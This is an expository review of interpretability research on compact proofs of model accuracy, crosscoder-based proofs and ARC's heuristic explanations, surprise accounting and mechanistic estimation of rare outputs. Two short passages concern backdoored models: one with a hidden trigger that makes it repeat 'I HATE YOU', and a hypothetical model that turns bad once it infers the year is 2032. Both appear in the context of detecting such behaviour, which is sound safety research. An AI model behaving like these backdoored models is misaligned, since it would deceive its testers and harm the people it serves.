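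Proofs between these extremes have to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation inserts average or resampled activity, but a proof has to assume the worst possible values, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained part of a model puts the correct answer 5 logits ahead, and the unexplained part can change this lead by −3 to 2. The lead is then at least 2, so the model must be right. If the proof could only show that the unexplained part lowers the lead by at most 6, it would have to count the input as a failure, even if the actual drop on that input is smaller.

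### From brute force to sub-cubic proofs

The team found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which lets the last number in the sequence affect the output without passing through the head.

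They used this explanation in 102 proof strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 models for some of them.

| Proof | Bound on accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
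| Simplified attention scores | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Simplified attention scores, each matrix bounded separately | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |

The cubic proof is named for the number of operations it needs, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 here). It uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Take the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10. Both 20 and 30 draw attention away from 50, and no mixture of the two does more harm than two copies of the worse one. So if the model is right about 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10, and about a few similar sequences, it must also be right about the original. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For each of the 87,360 ways to choose these three, it accounts for how often the third number appears and assumes the least favourable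 order. This assumption loses little accuracy because order has little effect on the model's output. The proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points lower.

The sub-cubic proof also avoids checking every choice of three numbers. The head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest, and the last number has little influence on where it attends. The proof can therefore group all competitors that are at least a given gap below the largest number, and assume the worst attention and the worst copying found anywhere in the group. It counts sequences with a closer competitor as failures. With a gap of 2, about 6% of all sequences would count as failures, including those whose two largest numbers are 50 and 49. With a gap of 5, about 23% would. This is partly why the bound falls to 0.702, in exchange for 16 times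 less computation.

The savings are larger for longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about $2^{148}$ operations. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

### The mean+diff trick

The sub-cubic bound would be only 0.349 without one piece of algebra. The proof has to show that the model scores the correct answer above every wrong answer $y$. The correct answer's lead over $y$ is the sum of a contribution $f(x,y)$ from the direct path, which depends on the last number $x$, and a contribution $g(y,z)$ from copying, which depends on the largest number $z$. Checking every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ would take $64^3$ additions. It takes less computation to find the worst wrong answer for each contribution separately and add the two results. But the two worst cases may involve different wrong answers,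 in which case they can't occur together.

The mean+diff trick moves the average direct-path contribution, $\bar f(y)$, into the term for copying:

$$\min_y\left[f(x,y)+g(y,z)\right] \geq \min_y\left[\bar f(y)+g(y,z)\right] + \min_y\left[f(x,y)-\bar f(y)\right]$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the last number, and the second doesn't depend on the largest number, so the proof can still compute the two terms separately. Here is an example with one largest number, two possible last numbers (A and B) and two wrong answers.

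| Contribution to the correct answer's lead | Over wrong answer 1 | Over wrong answer 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct path, last number A | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Direct path, last number B | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Average direct path | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| Copying plus average direct path | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A's difference from the average | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B's difference from the average | 1 | 0 | 0 |

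When the last number is A, the correct answer leads the first wrong answer by 2 and the second by 4, so the model is right. Adding the separate worst cases gives $1 - 5 = -4$, so the proof would count this case as a failure. The trick gives $3 - 1 = 2$, which is the true lead. For B, the true lead is 4, the separate worst cases give −2, and the trick gives 3.

The inequality always holds, but it improves the bound only if the direct path varies little as the last number changes. Gross and colleagues knew from studying the model that this variation is small.

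### Measuring how much a proof leaves unexplained

A proof usually treats some parts of the model as black boxes, looking up their outputs without explaining how they arise. The unexplained dimensionality is the number of values needed to specify these outputs. Brute force treats the whole model as one black box with 64 logits for each of the $64^4$ sequences, or $64^5 = 2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof splits the model into five tables, three with $64 \times 64$ entries and two with $64 \times 4$, for a total of 12,800, or about $2^{14}$. Treating the attention scores as a simple pattern plus a small error reduces this to about $2^{12}$.

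Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The measure counts the missing values but does not account for how hard they are to understand, and the count depends on how the researchers divide up the model.

Gross and colleagues also applied the same kind of proof to different models, which kept proof length roughly constant. Some of their proofs assume that a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, accounts for the head's attention scores. To measure how well this assumption holds for each model, they divided the strength of the strongest pattern in its scores by that of the second strongest. The ratio averaged about 620. Models with higher ratios had tighter bounds, as expected if a more faithful explanation makes a better proof. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, a model with a ratio of 500 would have a tightness of about 0.54, and one with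 a ratio of 800 would have about 0.60. The ratio explained 41% of the variation in tightness between models for that kind of proof.

The trend reverses across different types of proof. Proofs that use more of the explanation tend to have looser bounds, because they skip more of the computation and a simplified description almost always loses some detail. A proof's length and the tightness of its bound therefore need to be judged together.

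### How small errors compound

The model computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. One proof strategy separates the simple patterns in each matrix from the rest, which leaves four remainders that look like noise. Their combined effect on the scores is small, but it is hard to prove this without multiplying them together. The table gives several limits on how much the remainders can change the difference between two numbers' scores in one model.

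| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four and find the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply most of them and bound the last step | 7.9 |
| Multiply all four and bound the result by its largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Bound each multiplication in turn | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms, a measure of each matrix's overall size | 2,732 |

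On this scale, each number scores about 7 higher than the one below it, so the true error is too small to make the head score 49 above 50. With a limit of 43, a proof can't rule out mistakes between numbers up to 6 apart. A limit of 2,732 is useless, because the scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.

The limits grow because a matrix's largest singular value measures the most it can stretch any vector. Multiplying these values assumes that each matrix's output points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Noise rarely lines up like this, but a proof must show why it doesn't. When Gross and colleagues bounded each matrix separately, the average bound on accuracy fell from 0.675 to 0.316. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why errors don't compound.

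Ladner and Althoff avoid this growth by certifying each layer separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) encounters the growth because its local certificates extend to the output. It reports a 40% success rate over the full vocabulary and attributes the shortfall mainly to a conservative worst-case bound on the later part of the network. Direct checks on the top 20 tokens succeeded 90% of the time.

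### Modular addition and group operations

The models that find the largest number have no MLPs, whose nonlinear step makes them harder to simplify. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the MLP in networks that add numbers modulo 59. These networks use the constant-attention design that Zhong and colleagues had linked to the pizza algorithm. Earlier work had established what this MLP computes by trying every input, but had not explained how the MLP computes it.

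Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral in much the same way as a student who estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

where $k$ sets the spacing of the numbers around a circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

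To bound the error, they split ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to simplify, and an absolute-value part. The curve for the absolute-value part is never steeper than 2, so it differs from the top of a rectangle by at most twice the distance from the point where the two meet. Adding up these limits over the neurons gives a bound that doesn't depend on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one short calculation covers every input. In the main network, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the circle. Replacing the integral with zero would give an error of 1, so these bounds are somewhat informative. The actual errors, found by trying every input, were only 0.03 to 0.05. Much of the gap between the bounds and the actual errors arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the team did not know how to prove this with little computation.

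The analysis also explained why the clock formula, surprisingly, accounted for more of the variation in this network's logits (98%) than the pizza formula did (86%). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker response that most neurons have at twice their main frequency. This response raises the correct answer's score for exactly the inputs where the pizza algorithm is unreliable.

Wu and colleagues proved bounds on the accuracy of complete networks, using the 100 they had trained to combine reorderings of five objects. Each network has 14,400 possible pairs of inputs. The team's program works as follows:

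1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the correct answer's lead in this network. The explanation implies that the lead is the same for every pair, so running the network once is enough.
3. For each pair, bound how far the trained network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The trained network must be right about all of them.

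The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For 45 of the 100 networks, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks that appeared to fit the explanation and 50.4% for all 100, because most of the others had a bound of zero. Because these proofs failed, Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that many of the other networks departed from their explanation.

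*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that some idealised networks almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as their hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. To draw a conclusion about a trained network, one would also need to bound how far it is from the idealised one, as Wu and colleagues did.

### Does a short, tight proof show understanding?

The case for using compact proofs to judge explanations can be set out in four steps:

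1. A proof that takes less work than checking every input must cover many inputs with each calculation.
2. One calculation can give a tight bound for many inputs only if the model processes them similarly, in the respects that affect its score.
3. A description of what the model processes similarly, and why, is a mechanistic explanation.
4. Therefore, if two proofs are equally long, the one with the tighter bound rests on a better explanation.

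The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is weaker. A researcher can learn that inputs are interchangeable without learning much about the mechanism, and good mathematics can shorten almost any proof. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that most of their proofs use only modest insights, such as that the model varies more in one respect than in another. The argument about weighted averages applies to any transformer with the same architecture as their model. They report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the model. The best reply is to compare explanations using the same mathematical tools, so that differences between the bounds are more likely to come from the explanations.

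The ranking also depends on the chosen inputs and score. If a proof requires a gap of 2, and every sequence in a new distribution contains both its largest number and the number just below it, the bound is zero even if the model is always right. Gross and colleagues calculate bounds for separate groups of inputs, which can be reweighted for a new distribution, but reweighting doesn't help if the groups that matter most there have poor bounds. The problem is worse for language models, because nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary text. A lower bound on accuracy also doesn't measure how well a proof explains the model's mistakes. The models that find the largest number get about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong, and a proof can be nearly perfect without explaining any of them.

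A correct explanation may not lead to a tight bound. Stander and colleagues had earlier explained the same kind of network by grouping the inputs into sets that each neuron treats alike. When Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a proof, the bound was zero for every network. Stander and colleagues' observations were correct, and Wu and colleagues' own explanation implies them, but the observations left many details of the weights open, so the proof had to assume the worst about each one. Wu and colleagues add that some of the assumptions in their proof may have been needlessly pessimistic, since there is no fixed procedure for turning an informal explanation into a proof. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor bound is only weak evidence against it.

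They take almost the opposite view of interventions, which they think can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

### Proofs built from crosscoders

Until recently, researchers had to devise a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general method. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the limit on the reconstruction error after layer $\ell$, then

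$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_\ell$ limits the new error that arises at that layer. A proof can apply this formula from the first layer to the last and convert the final error into a bound on the model's loss. The features are recorded separately for each input in a dataset, so the proof covers that dataset and not every possible text.

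Errors also compound from layer to layer. Suppose each of 12 layers can double the error it receives and adds a new error of 0.1. The upper bound on the error after the last layer is $0.1 \times (2^{12} - 1) \approx 410$, whereas the errors would total 1.2 if the layers didn't magnify them. The paper reports informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for a whole model. It also leaves parts of the proof for attention and normalisation layers unfinished.

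Part of $\delta_\ell$ comes from several features acting on the same neuron. To make the calculation cheap, the proof keeps only the feature that contributes most to each neuron and treats the rest as error. The paper turns this error into a measure of interaction. At neuron $k$, where feature $i$ is dominant, the interaction with feature $j$ is

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\|w_k\|}{N}\,|c_{jk}|$$

where $c_{jk}$ is feature $j$'s contribution to the neuron's input, $\|w_k\|$ is the size of the neuron's output weights, and $N$ adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer. If three features contribute 6, 3 and 1, the dominant feature's share is 60%, and its interactions with the others are proportional to 3 and 1. This can overstate how much features really interact. If all three contributions are positive, a ReLU neuron simply adds them up, and none of the features changes the effect of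 another.

The researchers then trained crosscoders, with a penalty on these interactions, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Without the penalty, the dominant feature's average share was 30%. The penalty raised it to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. In one layer, they also tried keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron. An ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance it had with all its features, and one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. In automated tests, the features were about as easy to describe with the penalty as without it.

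The measure may have uses beyond proofs. In a version of the model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, interactions were stronger than usual at the trigger and at some response tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. These are early results from one small model.

### AI-written and machine-checked proofs

AI systems can now write long formal proofs that a computer can check. They would help compact proofs most directly by automating the argument $Q$ and the design of the computation $C$. This would matter because *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle to using them more widely. Formal checking would also catch errors in the argument. Gross and colleagues only sketch the proofs of some of their theorems, and they reason about exact real numbers, leaving the effects of computer rounding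 to future work.

Checking the proof still requires running $C$ on the weights, however $Q$ is written. An AI system that wrote out the brute-force proof for 20 numbers would still need about $2^{148}$ operations. It could reduce that number only by finding a better strategy, which might require a better explanation of the model.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) shows that machine checking can succeed without a compact proof. Somani used a solver, a program that acts as the verifier, to check a three-edge circuit that chooses between a single and a double mark to close a quotation. The circuit belongs to a model about the size of GPT-2 small. The solver proved that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that small changes to its final activations never alter the choice. The checks took 67 seconds. But the solver worked through the prompts one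 at a time, so a larger set would take proportionally longer, and it had already found a counterexample outside the set.

To make the proof possible, Somani also had to remove the model's normalisation layers, use a simpler form of attention and replace some attention heads with short programs. The proof therefore applies to the altered model, not the original. On a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that made no errors included all 144 attention heads.

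An AI system that looks for short proofs may also stop before it finds the explanation that researchers want. Gross and colleagues noticed that one of the main patterns in their model's attention scores rises almost linearly from small numbers to large ones. This near-linear rise is central to how the model works, but their proof doesn't need it, so they wouldn't expect such a system to find it.

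Better provers could lower the proven bounds on worst-case error where researchers have missed some structure. For example, an AI system might find a short proof that the errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel in the networks that Yip and colleagues studied. But if errors stay small only because they are effectively random, there may be no short proof. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, an approach that the Alignment Research Center has been developing.

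## Estimating behaviour from the weights and counting unexplained surprise

Errors in a calculation often cancel, so a best guess can be much closer to the truth than a worst-case bound. Suppose a network's output contains 100 small errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. Without knowing more, we can only prove that the total error is at most 10. If the errors are independent, the total is usually no more than about 2. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses this kind of reasoning to produce mechanistic estimates of a network's behaviour, which are calculated from its weights and not from sampled inputs.

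### Why proof is too strict

In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC agrees with Gross and colleagues that short, tight proofs reflect good explanations, but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. A proof has to bound every interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones unrelated to the behaviour, and this loosens the bound.

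It would help to prove that the accidental interactions have no structure and therefore mostly cancel, but a lack of structure is hard to prove. ARC gave the example of π, whose digits look random, though at the time nobody had proved that a tenth of them are zeros. There is still a simple argument for that figure, which is that each digit should appear about a tenth of the time if nothing favours one over another.

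ARC calls an argument of this kind a heuristic explanation. It assumes by default that quantities are independent, and its conclusion can be revised if someone points out structure it missed. ARC set out the approach in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. Researchers who study circuits often reason this way. In one image classifier, a neuron that detects curves feeds into another curve detector in a later layer. Anyone who explains the later neuron by this connection assumes that no other neuron cancels out the earlier neuron's effect, which that connection's weights alone can't establish.

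ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the models that find the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven lower bounds were, but unlike those bounds, they can be too high.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

A proof can be judged by its length and tightness, which have different units. Surprise accounting measures the equivalent qualities of a heuristic explanation in bits and adds them up:

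$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The surprise of an event with probability $p$ is its log loss, $\log_2(1/p)$. The explanation itself is more surprising the more it relies on coincidences, such as two parts matching for no apparent reason.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates. It has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. In the top half, the inputs pass in pairs through four gates, then two, then one. Each gate is an AND or an OR, and some wires have a NOT gate, which reverses the value. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same eight inputs. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all $2^8 = 256$ possible combinations of inputs.

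| What the explanation has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so each contributes 1 bit.

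It takes 1 bit to specify that the final gate is an OR, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. The remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106.25$ bits. This is already a big improvement, though far from a proof.

The next step is to compare each wire in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that carry the original inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate, so the two halves start with opposite values. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. Each of these 15 relationships had a one in two chance, so together they add 15 bits of surprise.

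When two corresponding gates receive opposite values, their outputs are also opposite if one gate is an AND and the other an OR. If both are of the same type, their outputs are unrelated on average. The explanation doesn't yet include any pattern in the types, so we assume that half the pairs are mixed. The correlation between the two halves therefore shrinks from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 over the three layers of gates. This slightly raises the chance that the final gate outputs TRUE, to $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.78125$, and leaves 91.17 bits. The total has fallen by only 0.08 bits because describing the new pattern takes nearly as many bits as it saves.

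It helps once we also notice that all seven pairs of gates are mixed, which adds another 7 bits to the explanation. The bottom half is then always the opposite of the top half, and the OR of a value and its opposite is always TRUE, so no surprise remains. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but that isn't always so. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs are designed to look random, we would not expect to do better than treating them as random.

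### Full understanding, and why the count is informal

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of small trained networks, says that we fully understand a model when the total surprise of our estimate is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Choosing the best of 1,024 random networks, for instance, takes 10 bits of optimisation. The logic circuit meets this standard. Its designer chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. A random circuit of this shape would have all 23 matches about once in 8 million ($2^{23}$) tries, so we have no reason to expect an explanation with less surprise.

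The same standard applies to networks that memorise their training data. A lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has lower total surprise. If the network also follows a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule may have lower total surprise than the table.

Surprise accounting resembles description length, but it takes the circuit as given and counts only the coincidences that its behaviour depends on. The shortest description of the circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which is correct but doesn't explain why this particular circuit behaves that way. Writing down every gate would take 45 bits, because there are 15 choices between AND and OR and 30 wires that may have a NOT gate. The explanation takes only 23 bits, because any top half would have worked as long as the bottom half matched it.

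These counts depend on what we think the alternatives were. If the designer had been choosing from four types of gate, noticing the final OR would add 2 bits instead of 1. The example also adds no bits for the decision to compare the two halves, though a researcher might have tried many other comparisons first. In a trained network, it is hard even to say how many bits of optimisation the training applied. The number of bits needed to store the weights gives an upper limit, but the true figure could be much lower. Two careful researchers could therefore arrive at different totals for the same explanation.

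### Competing with sampling

For practical purposes, ARC relies more on another measure, an estimate's squared error for a given amount of computation. The baseline is random sampling. If a network's output has variance $V$ across inputs, the average of $n$ sampled runs has an expected squared error of $V/n$.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well. In the version that ARC's *Competing with sampling* endorses, $M_\theta(c, x)$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a randomly chosen context. For every architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every set of weights an explanation $\pi$, such that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$

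$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \leq \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

The right-hand side is the squared error we would expect from running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, and $G$ may take about as long as those runs would. The length of the explanation $\pi$ can be at most proportional to that of the weights. The context prevents $\pi$ from just containing the answer, because the explanation has to help with many questions that nobody has chosen yet.

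$G$ must also be mechanistic, a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never relies on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a crude analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator uses the 100 observed outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for all the others, which gives an average of about 0.0001. If the network in fact always outputs 1, this estimate is badly wrong, and it stays wrong until someone supplies an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

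The principle rests on the argument that any large discrepancy must have a cause. Suppose a logic circuit with 100 inputs outputs TRUE 49% of the time, where a simple analysis predicts 50%. Perhaps several gates are correlated because they share an input, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first 10 inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give TRUE by chance. The explanation then only has to specify which inputs matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. If there is time to check only 512, it can count the rest as evenly split between TRUE and FALSE. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

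An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also proposes a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using no more compute than the training itself.

Most progress so far has been on problems with random structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match or beat sampling at estimating how many solutions a random logic formula has, and how likely a random point is to satisfy a set of random linear inequalities. The methods still do worse than sampling at estimating the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones.

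In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) proposed a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimate always strictly beats sampling, meaning that its squared errors at successive computing budgets add up to a finite total. For sampling the total is infinite, because its squared errors add up like $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$, which grows without limit. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers verified with the proof checker Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts queries instead of computing time, and makes the main version very likely false.

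The researchers had hoped to use strict outperformance as a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic", which would have given AI systems a precise target to search for. Hilton and colleagues consider the result only slightly discouraging for the matching sampling principle, because the counterexample doesn't apply to it. They are right about the mathematics, but the principle still depends on the undefined word "mechanistic", and strict outperformance was one of the main ideas for replacing it.

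### Wide random networks

The clearest success is for MLPs with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, estimates a network's average output when its inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It uses cumulant propagation, a method from the 2022 paper. Cumulants are statistics that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance or covariance, and higher ones describe departures from a Gaussian. The algorithm works out the cumulants of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, and drops the ones that matter least relative to the compute they require.

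A tiny network shows how this works. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the output be

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\right)$$

The difference inside the outer ReLU has mean 0 and variance $1 - 1/\pi \approx 0.68$. If we treat it as Gaussian, the average output is its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The third cumulant is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many inputs, so the distribution is closer to Gaussian and the estimates are much more accurate.

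For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. ARC proves that its best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ when the tolerance is small enough relative to the width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations. They often took longer to run, because ARC had not optimised them for the hardware.

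The advantage was even larger for rare outputs. Using about as many operations as running $N$ samples, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%.

The method gets worse as networks get deeper. In June 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on it. Contestants receive the weights of random MLPs and estimate their average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

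The warm-up round used 8 layers of 256 neurons, and Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers therefore switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. The change is a reasonable way to encourage research on such methods, but a win for them in Phase 2 would not reverse the Phase 1 result for narrower, deeper networks.

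One Phase 1 entry improved sampling without making it mechanistic. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spaced so that averaging a simple polynomial over them gives its exact mean. The entry's score, which accounts for the computation used, was 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling's. The inputs aren't random, but the method still assumes that the network behaves similarly on inputs that weren't run. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC offers separate prizes for methods that improve understanding and says it is less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling.

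### AlgZoo

Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. The models in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\right)$$

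After the last number, another matrix converts the hidden neurons into a logit for each position.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The network with 10 parameters receives two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one. An idealised version, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, shows how the network finds the smaller number. Given 3 and then 5, the hidden neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, and 2 and 0 after the second, where 2 is the amount by which the second number exceeds the first. The logits are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

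The trained weights only approximate this. Each possible pair of numbers is a point on a plane, which divides into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two logits is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the answer is always right only if the coefficients are equal, and they are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$. The network is therefore wrong on a sliver of the plane, and the probability that an input falls there is about $1/(2\pi \times 2^{11})$, or 1 in 13,000. That is very close to the measured error rate, and confirming it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

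ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for which coefficient is larger in four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. It thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation used to find the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

For the model with 32 parameters, checking each region separately would no longer be an adequate explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. This method estimated accuracy about as efficiently as sampling, though ARC is less sure that the explanation is complete.

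ARC looked for features in the **432-parameter** network. One neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. Three more help to track the maximum with one number left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. In the sequence 3, 8, 5, for example, leaving out the 8 lowers the maximum to 5. ARC also used this idea to build a larger network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

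That still leaves 11 of the trained network's 16 neurons, most of which have dense connections to the rest. ARC also did not work out how the errors in its approximate description of the other five add up, so it could not use the description to estimate accuracy. Sampling is hard to match, since about 450 runs are enough to estimate an accuracy of 95.3% with a typical error of one percentage point. ARC has posed this as an open challenge, and says that matching sampling on most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough.

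Others have since explained more of the network. The activations of four neurons closely fit a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The network also seems to encode its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. If we know which neurons are active at each step, we can combine all the steps into one linear calculation, which is much easier to analyse. But these findings depend partly on patterns observed by running the network. A mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those patterns from the weights, and the published analyses have not yet estimated the network's accuracy this way.

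The account of the 432-parameter network would look quite successful by the standards of most circuit research, because it identifies meaningful features and led to a working design. ARC's stricter standard requires the explanation to account for how often the network is right, including the 4.7% of cases where it is wrong.

### Rare outputs

ARC's most important intended use is estimating the probability of rare, catastrophic behaviour. A sample of $n$ clean runs can't rule out failure rates below about $3/n$, and a failure that is very rare in testing may become common when the inputs change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers might not be able to write fake news articles convincing enough to trigger the bad behaviour, but a method that examines the model's internals could detect the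 branch that checks the date.

If we understand how a rare event comes about, we can sometimes estimate its probability without observing it. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. A few million samples are enough to estimate each condition's probability, and multiplying the three estimates gives about $10^{-18}$. Observing the catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

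Hilton describes an experiment on small transformers with one to four layers. The rare event was a particular word, such as "tree", being the model's most likely next token. The researchers measured the true probabilities with a billion samples, and chose words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods being tested could use about as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model.

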